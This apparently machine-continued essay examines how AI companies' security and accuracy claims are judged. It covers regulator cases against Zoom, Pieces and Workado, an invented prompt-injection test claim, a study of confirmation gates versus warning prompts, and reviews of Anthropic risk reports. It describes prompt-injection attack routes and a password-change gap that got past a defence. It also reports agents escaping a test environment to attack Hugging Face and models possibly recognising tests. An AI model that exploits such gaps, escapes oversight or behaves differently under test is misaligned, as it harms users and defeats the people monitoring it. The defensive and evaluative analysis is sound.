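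## Zoom, Pieces Technologies and Workado: claims judged by regulators

Apple publishes PCC's software so that researchers can look for counterexamples to its privacy promise. Few companies do this, but in the United States a regulator can demand the evidence behind a claim. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, has brought cases against the video-calling company Zoom and Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. The Texas attorney general reached a similar settlement with Pieces Technologies, which makes AI software for hospitals.

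### Evidence before the advertisement

Under US law, a company needs a "reasonable basis" for an objective claim about its product before publishing it. In a policy statement, the FTC (1984) explains that lacking one is itself an unfair and deceptive practice, because buyers would rely less on a claim if they knew the seller had nothing to support it. Evidence gathered afterwards does not excuse the company, so a company that guesses a figure breaks the law even if the guess proves right, although the FTC may then choose not to sue.

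An advertiser that writes "tests prove" must have those tests. If an advertisement doesn't indicate how much evidence supports a claim, the FTC decides how much is required by considering, among other things, the harm a false claim would do, the cost of producing evidence, and how much evidence experts would think reasonable. By that reasoning, the seller of an agent that makes payments needs better evidence than the seller of a chatbot that writes poems. Advertisers also need evidence for claims that an advertisement only implies, if that interpretation is reasonable.

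This avoids much of the problem that Herley raised, which is that no observation can show that a product is secure. The FTC can demand a company's documents to check whether it had test results on the day it published a claim. It usually does so privately, so the public sees the evidence only if a case follows, and often not even then.

### Zoom and the keys

From at least June 2016, Zoom told customers that its meetings had end-to-end encryption, which means only the participants can decrypt them. The FTC's *In the Matter of Zoom Video Communications, Inc., Complaint* quotes the promise of "End-to-end encryption for all meetings" on Zoom's website and describes a similar message in an app pop-up. Zoom defined the term correctly in a 2019 white paper.

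The FTC alleged that Zoom's servers, some of them in China, held keys that would have let the company read its customers' meetings, except those that customers hosted on their own servers. Zoom had also advertised 256-bit keys while using 128-bit ones, and had left recordings unencrypted for up to 60 days although it had told customers that it stored them securely. In April 2020, Zoom apologised for "incorrectly suggesting" that its meetings could use end-to-end encryption, and acknowledged that it had not used the term in its commonly accepted sense.

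The shorter keys alone probably put nobody at risk, because a 128-bit key is still far too long to guess. Where Zoom kept the keys mattered much more, because it determined whether Zoom could listen in. It also made the FTC's case simple, because end-to-end encryption has an accepted definition based on how a system is built. The FTC did not have to find anyone who had eavesdropped on a meeting.

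Zoom settled in November 2020 without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *In the Matter of Zoom Video Communications, Inc., Decision and Order* forbids Zoom to misrepresent its security and requires a security programme that includes a penetration test at least once a year. An outside assessor must review the programme every two years for 20 years. The assessor must list the evidence examined and the hours each person worked, and may not rely mainly on what Zoom's managers say. Few process claims by AI companies include this much detail.

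Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement because they thought it gave misled users too little redress (LexBlog, 2020). Zoom paid no fine, but each violation of the order may cost it up to $43,280, according to the FTC.

### Pieces and one error in 100,000

The Pieces and Workado cases concern accuracy, not security, and neither involved an attacker. Pieces, a Dallas company, sells software that summarises patients' condition and treatment for hospital staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of "<1 per 100,000". A hallucination is a false or misleading statement generated by a model. In a press release announcing the settlement, the Texas Attorney General (2024) said that at least four major Texas hospitals, which it did not name, were giving Pieces patient data in real time. The attorney general's office concluded that the company's figures were "likely inaccurate"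 but did not give a corrected rate.

A rate that low is very hard to support. By the rule of thumb given earlier for attack rates, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe error to be 95% confident that the rate was below 1 in 100,000. Pieces had generated more than enough summaries for such a review, over 5.4 million according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, but at five minutes a summary, checking 300,000 would take 25,000 hours. The result would also depend on which errors the reviewers counted as severe.

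WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024) sets out the terms. For five years, whenever Pieces advertises a figure of this kind, it must either explain what the figure means and how the company calculated it, or hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim. It must also tell customers about known limitations and about misuses that could cause harm.

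Pieces paid no penalty and denied wrongdoing. It told the HIPAA Journal that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately and that the attorney general's press release misrepresented the agreement. The two sides' public statements don't include enough information to decide who was right, which is a good reason for requiring publication of the method.

### Workado's borrowed accuracy figure

Workado advertised that its AI Content Detector could tell human writing from AI writing "with 98.3% accuracy". It sold unlimited use for $49 a month, mainly to people who write marketing copy and other everyday text. It said it had trained the detector on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays.

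According to the FTC's *In the Matter of Workado, LLC, Complaint*, students in Norway, not Workado, built and trained the model for an undergraduate thesis and put it online for anyone to use. They trained it on abstracts of research papers, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. The 98.3% figure came from the students' tests on academic writing, and Workado did no tests of its own. The students also published results for other kinds of text. On a mixture of human and AI writing, the model's best accuracy was 74.5%, and it recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written texts.

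The FTC's press release then confused the two figures. It gave the accuracy on general content as 53% and said that the product "did no better than a coin toss", but 53.2% is the share of AI-written texts that the model caught. If this figure and the 74.5% overall accuracy come from one test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the model cleared about 96% of the human ones, since the average of 53.2% and 95.8% is 74.5%. A coin toss would have wrongly flagged half of them. Workado's claim was still badly wrong, but the difference matters to students who could be falsely accused of cheating.

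Workado also settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *In the Matter of Workado, LLC, Decision and Order*, issued in August 2025, bars it from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them. The company must keep its test data, its reasons for thinking the data suits the product's expected uses, and any results that contradict its claims. It also had to email its subscribers about the settlement.

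Two advocacy groups asked the FTC to require independent testing as well, but it declined, saying the order already protected consumers enough. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) had described a requirement to post a summary of the evidence online within a day of making a claim. The final order has no such requirement, although its definitions still refer to one. Workado therefore has to keep its evidence for the FTC but does not have to show it to customers. The Texas agreement is better in this respect because Pieces has to explain its figures publicly or pay an auditor to check them.

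### From accuracy rates to attack rates

Workado used a result obtained on academic writing to sell a tool for marketing copy. A company makes the same mistake when it tests a guardrail on a fixed list of old attacks and then advertises that it "blocks 99% of prompt injections". The figure may be correct for that list, but the block rate may still fall sharply under adaptive attacks, as Nasr and colleagues found.

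Security claims need fresher evidence than accuracy claims do, because attackers look for whatever a filter misses, while most marketing copy isn't written to fool a detector. If the FTC applied Workado's terms to a company's claimed attack success rate, the company would need evidence that was still valid each time it repeated the figure. It might have to retest after every new model or published attack. Those terms bind only Workado, however, and Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025) notes that the standards of evidence for claims about AI performance are still developing.

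### The lawsuits of 2026

No US regulator or court appears to have ruled yet on a claim that an LLM product resists prompt injection or jailbreaks. The order that took Claude Fable 5 off the market was based on export controls, not advertising.

The nearest case is California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight, yet missed signs that agents had got out. OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face. If the state can show that OpenAI promised constant oversight, this account will be hard to reconcile with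 that promise.

California is challenging a claim about how OpenAI conducts its research, not one about how well its products protect customers. The state wants $2,500 for each proven violation, according to EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026). Four non-profits have also sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX under the same state law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with harm that agents did to outsiders, such as unauthorised access to an Australian government health database.

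The FTC may bring its own case. In September it confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies but declined to say more (Associated Press, *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers*, 2026).

### What the contract takes back

A contract may withdraw a security claim that a customer relied on. OpenAI's December 2024 terms of use for individuals provide the service "as is" and do not warrant that a user's content will be secure. Where the law allows, they also limit OpenAI's liability to the greater of $100 or what the user paid in the previous twelve months. Someone who pays $20 a month could therefore recover at most $240, even if they lost their job because of a leak. Business customers have separate contracts and more room to negotiate.

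Such terms are common in software, and open-source projects disclaim at least as much. They limit what a customer can recover under the contract, but the FTC can still act on a false advertisement, and it does not accept that fine print corrects a misleading headline.

### Does liability make claims vaguer?

The FTC based its deception charges against Zoom on specific statements about encryption, recordings and a software update, though it also quoted the company's promises to take "security seriously" and to treat privacy and security "as the highest priority". A cautious lawyer could conclude that Zoom should have published only the slogans. That advice has some support in US law, because advertisers need no evidence for "puffery", which the ANA (2024), an advertisers' association, describes as obvious exaggeration and other claims that nobody can measure. The term "enterprise-grade" may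 well count as puffery.

Vague claims also give buyers less information. The Heritage Foundation's *Time to Reform FTC Advertising Regulation* argues that regulators should weigh a claim's value to the public against the harm if it proves wrong. It gives the example of health claims for breakfast cereals, which led competitors to advertise useful facts about food. If companies feared a lawsuit over every attack rate they published, Anthropic might stop reporting its unflattering ones.

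But vague claims are also less persuasive. Zoom advertised its encryption because customers had told it that encryption mattered to them, and a slogan would have persuaded them less. Vague wording can also be risky, since the ANA warns that a phrase can be puffery in one context and an objective claim in another. The Texas agreement still lets Pieces publish precise figures if it explains them. The penalties have also been mild. None of the three companies paid a fine, although the FTC (2026) collected $930,000 from Cox Media Group and two other firms over false claims for an AI marketing service. The objection is therefore strongest against heavy penalties for honest mistakes, which US regulators have not imposed in these cases.

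### What EU law requires makers to declare

The law can prevent vague claims by specifying what a company must declare, as the EU's AI Act does for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Their makers must state in the instructions the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that they tested and that users can expect, along with any known circumstances that could change those levels. The systems must also resist outsiders' attempts to alter their behaviour, including through inputs designed to cause a model to make mistakes, which seems to include prompt injection.

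The Act originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers have moved to postpone them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. An ordinary email assistant or browser agent is usually not high-risk, so its maker would not have to declare an attack rate. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to test them against attacks since August 2025, but the Act does not require them to publish how often the attacks succeed.

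The Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices more broadly. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers will have to assess the security risks of their products, sell them without known exploitable vulnerabilities, and sign a declaration that they meet the Act's requirements. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have already had to send the authorities a first warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. The Act mostly excludes services that run entirely in the cloud, which leaves out many chatbots.

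Both laws require an "appropriate" level of security and leave the maker to propose what level is appropriate. A maker of high-risk AI could meet the duty to declare by reporting a good result against a weak attacker, much as Workado reported a good result on academic abstracts. Regulators would then have to judge whether the test suited the product, but they have no settled standard for judging tests of attacks on LLMs.

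## How to write a security claim that can be proved wrong

Regulators have no settled standard for judging tests of attacks on LLMs, but a company can put enough detail into a security claim for outsiders to judge it themselves. "Blocks 99% of prompt injections" includes almost no detail. The table below rewrites that claim for an email assistant called Postroom. The product and the numbers are invented.

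| Part of the claim | What the company would publish |
|---|---|
| Version and date | The claim covers Postroom 4.2 with its default settings. Testing ended on 12 November 2026. The claim expires on 28 February 2027, or earlier if the company changes the model or the filter. |
| Attacker and access | An outsider who can email the user and practise on their own copy of Postroom, but cannot log in to the user's account or change its settings. |
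| Effort allowed | Twelve testers from an outside company worked for 1,920 hours on 400 scenarios. They could make up to 50 attempts at each and adjust every attempt after seeing the last one fail. |
| Harm counted | Postroom sends text from the user's mailbox to an address the user has not approved. Wrong summaries do not count. |
| Result | Testers succeeded in 4 of the 400 scenarios, or 1.0% (95% interval: 0.4% to 2.5%). With the filter off, they succeeded in 92, or 23%. |
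| Cost to ordinary use | Postroom completed 912 of 1,000 ordinary tasks with the filter on and 931 with it off. |
| What would refute the claim | The company claims a rate of no more than 3%. A repeat under the same rules refutes this if testers succeed in 20 or more of 400 new scenarios. |
| Who may test | Any customer or researcher, on accounts they own. The company will not sue them or close their accounts, and they may publish their results after 30 days. |
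| What the company will do | If a repeat refutes the claim, the company will withdraw it within five working days, email every customer, and refund anyone who cancels. |

The original headline is still true, since testers failed in 99% of the scenarios, but the same test supports other headlines. Four of nearly 20,000 attempts succeeded, so the company could also advertise that it blocks 99.98% of attempts. With the filter off, testers broke 92 scenarios and failed in the other 308. If the four scenarios they broke with the filter on were among those 92, the filter stopped the attacks in 88 of 92, or about 96%.

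The company claims 3% rather than 1% because a true rate as high as 2.5% could still have produced this result by luck. If the true rate were exactly 3%, a repeat would produce 12 successes on average, and 20 or more only about one time in fifty. But if the true rate were 4%, a repeat would reach 20 less than one time in five, so catching small exaggerations would take many more scenarios. These calculations assume that the scenarios aren't mostly variations on one trick.

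The model version in a security claim matters because readers tend to apply a reassuring result to whatever the company sells now. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it pointed out a limit on which models the report covered. The report's claims applied to Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, but not to the much stronger Claude Mythos Preview.

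A description of the attacker and the harm lets buyers see which dangers the company did not test. Postroom's testers sent emails, so the result doesn't show what happens when a user clicks a hostile link, as in SearchLeak. The filter's effect on ordinary use shows that it doesn't get its score by blocking everything.

Companies are least likely to publish the last two parts, which are permission to test the claim and a promised response if it fails. Terms of service often forbid security testing, and a claim that nobody may test is no easier to refute than a vague one. Without a promised response, a company can leave a refuted claim on its website. A company that has promised to email every customer about a failure has a good reason to test the claim properly before publishing it.

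A structural claim can be much shorter. If Postroom's software had no function for deleting email, the company could say so without a sample size or an interval, because a single deletion by Postroom would refute the claim.

### Two defences that both scored zero

A test result alone doesn't show whether a product's protection is structural. *The Same Zero*, an October 2026 paper by Yajie Yin, compares two pairs of defences that stopped every attack for different reasons.

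Yin used the model DeepSeek-chat to build a small agent that stores outside text in its memory and later acts on a user's request. Yin combined 30 malicious scenarios with 12 attack wordings, which gave 360 attacks on each set-up, and added 20 ordinary tasks. An attack counted as a success only if it actually changed something, such as by moving money in a test ledger or deleting a file.

The first two defences were ordinary software. A gate blocked any high-risk action unless the platform had recorded the user's confirmation, and the model could not write to that record. A second check restricted the action's details, such as who could receive a payment. The other two defences were a keyword filter and a prompt telling the model to ignore instructions in outside text.

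| Set-up | Successful attacks | Attacks in which the model proposed a high-risk action | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 33.3% | 49.2% | 20 of 20 |
| Confirmation gate and check on details | 0% | 49.7% | 20 of 20 |
| Warning prompt and keyword filter | 0% | 23.3% | 0 of 20 |

About half of the attacks manipulated the model behind the gate, but the software blocked the resulting actions. With the warning prompt, the model proposed a high-risk action in nearly a quarter of the attacks, but mostly left out details needed to complete it, such as the recipient. The warning prompt's zero therefore depended on how this particular model behaved. Buyers could see the difference if a company published the third column along with the second.

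The warning prompt also stopped the agent from completing any of the ordinary tasks. Twenty tasks is a small sample, but the gap is too large to be chance. The costs came out differently when Yin ran both pairs on AgentDojo's banking tasks, with 576 attacked runs for each set-up:

| Set-up | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 4.3% | 86.6% |
| Confirmation gate and check on details | 0.5% | 79.7% |
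| Warning prompt and keyword filter | 1.9% | 87.7% |

Here the software pair lowered the share of tasks completed by about seven percentage points, while the warning prompt did not lower it. Neither pair's attack success rate stayed at zero. The software pair's rate was lower, at 0.5% compared with 1.9%, but the difference could still be chance (*p* = 0.056). In a smaller check on some of the same tasks with another model, Kimi, the warning prompt again reduced the share of tasks completed, from 65.6% to 50.0%, while the software pair left it unchanged.

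A structural guarantee covers only the actions that its programmer remembered to include. All three attacks that got past the software pair were password changes. The rule checked recipients, and a password change has none, so the rule let all three through. Because of an oversight, the same rule also never checked the recipients of emails in AgentDojo.

In one banking task, the user legitimately asks the agent to pay a new landlord, whose account is the same one the attacker uses elsewhere in the benchmark. Any list of approved accounts will therefore either block the landlord or allow the attacker. On AgentDojo's travel, office and messaging tasks, where the legitimate recipients are harder to list in advance, the software pair was not significantly better than no defence.

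Yin predicts that the warning prompt will break under "an attack strong enough to defeat DeepSeek's refusal behavior". Seven rounds of adaptive attacks on the original testbed did not break it, although they raised the success rate against the keyword filter alone to 83.3%. As worded, the prediction can't be proved wrong, because any attack that fails was by definition not strong enough. Herley objected to the phrase "a sufficiently motivated attacker" for the same reason. The 1.9% attack success rate on AgentDojo better supports Yin's view, because some attacks there got past the same defences.

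The study has other limits. Yin, its only author, also built the defences, the scenarios and the testbed. The detailed logs of the software pair's banking runs were lost, and the benchmark's automatic checks had missed 11 attacks across the set-ups. Yin did not run CaMeL on the same tests. The paper also sorts 22 defences by the kind of guarantee they offer, but the models that rated them all came from a single family. Two of the models agreed on 20 of the 22, which suggests that the procedure is repeatable but not that the categories are right. The comparison of the two zeros doesn't depend on these ratings, and other researchers could repeat it with few resources.

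### Safety cases

Many security claims are too broad for a single test, but writers can divide them into smaller claims in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. They give evidence for each smaller claim, so critics can challenge a particular step. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms wrote safety cases long before AI developers did.

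*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, a 2025 paper by staff of the UK AI Security Institute and outside researchers, sets out a safety case for a hypothetical AI developer. Testers first estimate how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards. The developer then puts that estimate into a model of how many people the effort would deter and how much harm the rest could do. The model connects an effort figure, such as the hours Anthropic reported for its bounties, to a level of risk. After launch, the developer keeps updating the estimate and responds if the safeguards weaken.

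Suppose, as an invented and much simplified example, that 200 people a year want a chatbot's help with a serious crime. Getting past the safeguards takes about 50 hours, 5% of these people persist, and one in ten of those who persist commits the crime:

200 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 1 crime a year

The developer has said it will withdraw the product if the expected number exceeds two. Then someone posts a working jailbreak online. The effort required falls to an hour, 80% of people persist, and the expected number rises to 16. The safety case has failed, even though the testers measured the original effort correctly.

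The case would also fail if the testers were less skilled than the attackers, or if the developer took months to respond to a new jailbreak when it had assumed days. The 5% is probably the weakest number, because no test of the product can measure how many criminals give up.

A safety case can also fail because a safeguard wasn't working as the case's writers assumed. According to one security blogger's reading of a later Anthropic report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company disclosed a classifier gap that went unnoticed for eleven months. Anthropic retroactively raised its assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons.

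Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is structured much like a safety case. Its section on misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developer did not intend, rests on eight numbered claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can use covertly. The seventh, that the company's threat modelling is sufficient, is hard to test because a counterexample would have to be a threat Anthropic had overlooked.

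Anthropic also lists ways the argument could be wrong. One is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, which would make their good behaviour in tests weaker evidence for every claim that relies on it. Claims that share an assumption give less protection than the same number of independent claims. Copilot's filters had this weakness, and one email got past them all.

### Outside reviewers and what they may publish

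A developer that writes its own safety case has little reason to look hard for weak steps in the argument. METR has reviewed several parts of Anthropic's risk reports, including the February report's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It found the report's evidence "inadequate to establish this". Among other faults, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in an internal survey as a "no".

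In October 2026 METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), on the August report. The reviewers call their work "relatively lightweight", and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause it. They gave less credit to the safeguards and the training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

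The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. Those examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing, so METR could at least tell readers that the missing evidence was unfavourable.

Readers learned less from METR's next assessment, of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR published its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The table shows readers how much is missing, but they still have to trust METR's reasoning, which matters because the evidence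 could be interpreted in several ways. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from July's models was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The terms have been changing in METR's favour. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would get employee-like access to the company's systems. A Japanese news article by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, reports that the team has six people and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of its risk analysis. The lack of a veto matters less if Anthropic can still redact most of the important evidence.

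Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, works in a shared research centre that also hosts employees of AI companies, and has no powers that Anthropic couldn't take away. Gyges adds that accountants with such close ties to a client would have to withdraw from the audit. Gyges is right about powers, since a reviewer who depends on the company's permission can't do what a bank regulator does. The worry that METR is too friendly with Anthropic is harder to reconcile with reviews that found Anthropic's evidence inadequate twice in six months.

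Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence and method as they can, partly so that other scientists can tell a demanding evaluator from an overly friendly one (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026). Redactions make this only a partial remedy, but a reader who sees even half of the evidence can judge an evaluator better than one who sees only a verdict.

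### The White House timetable

In early December 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on dates for carrying out an AI accord they had signed in September (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The pledges are voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

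The promise to hire an auditor is easy to check if the company names the firm. The promise of minimum standards is much weaker, because almost any document could satisfy it unless the companies publish what they adopt. Under the White House wording in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company will also "aim to" have an independent board committee review its compliance by 31 January. A company could claim to have aimed for this even if it held no meeting.

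The controls are supposed to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Whether an incident breaks that promise will depend on who decides what was unexpected. The promise is also more about how the companies' models behave than about the security of the products built on them, so a customer choosing an email assistant may learn little from the audits.

Under the timetable, companies would also hire auditors a month before the standards are due. That may be sensible if the auditors help to write the standards, but doing so would make them less independent judges of those standards. Cotra had warned in September that talk of auditing was premature, because companies' statements about keeping control of their models are too imprecise to verify or disprove. In Cotra's view, outsiders should first investigate and publish evidence, which could later become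 the basis for standards.

### Objections to precise claims

Anthropic says it doesn't publish everything because some of the information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. The first is a serious reason to keep working attacks secret, especially before the flaw is fixed, but a poor reason to withhold how many attacks the testers tried. The Postroom table wouldn't help anyone write a hostile email. An attacker would learn from it that one scenario in a hundred can be broken with persistence, but could find that out by practising on a copy of the product.

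Withholding commercially sensitive details protects the company rather than its customers. Anthropic's redactions in November were also meant to avoid speeding up other AI developers. That is a fair concern about research methods, but Cotra points out that rivals also need detailed evidence to copy safety measures that work. A company can't easily share one kind of detail while withholding the other, and if it alone decides what to share, it has an incentive to withhold whatever is embarrassing.

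Another objection is that developers train on published tests, after which a good score proves little. Cotra says it is already hard to tell whether companies have taught their models to game alignment benchmarks. A sealed test partly solves this problem. An outside tester keeps the scenarios secret but publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the list before testing begins. When the claim expires, the tester releases the list, and anyone can use the fingerprint to check that nobody swapped the hard scenarios for easy ones.

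Sealing a test doesn't keep it secret from a company that runs the tested product on its own servers. The tester has to send the attacks to those servers, where the company can record them, and the company has the strongest incentive to train on them. The company could supply a copy of the product that keeps no logs, perhaps with attestation as evidence, or the tester could write new scenarios for every test.

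New scenarios are expensive. If Postroom's claim expired every three months and each test took 1,920 hours, the company would need about four full-time testers all year. Large developers can afford that, but a small company may have to make a narrower claim or rely on structural limits that need less testing. New scenarios may also be easier or harder than the old ones, which makes it hard to tell whether the product has improved. Testers can solve this by also running the new scenarios on the previous version, much as Anthropic ran one attacker against both its old and new browser safeguards in November 2025.

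A precise claim covers only what the testers measured, and this is the hardest objection to answer. A company could publish a sound confidence interval for the rate of an unlikely harm and still lead customers to believe they are safer than they are. An expiry date stops the company from repeating an old result after the product or the attacks have changed, but it doesn't make the original test broader.

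The company can list the untested routes next to the result, in the same size type. A vague claim has just as many gaps, but the buyer can't see them. A buyer whose staff often open documents shared by outsiders would see from the list that Postroom's testers had used only email, and could ask for a test with documents before signing.
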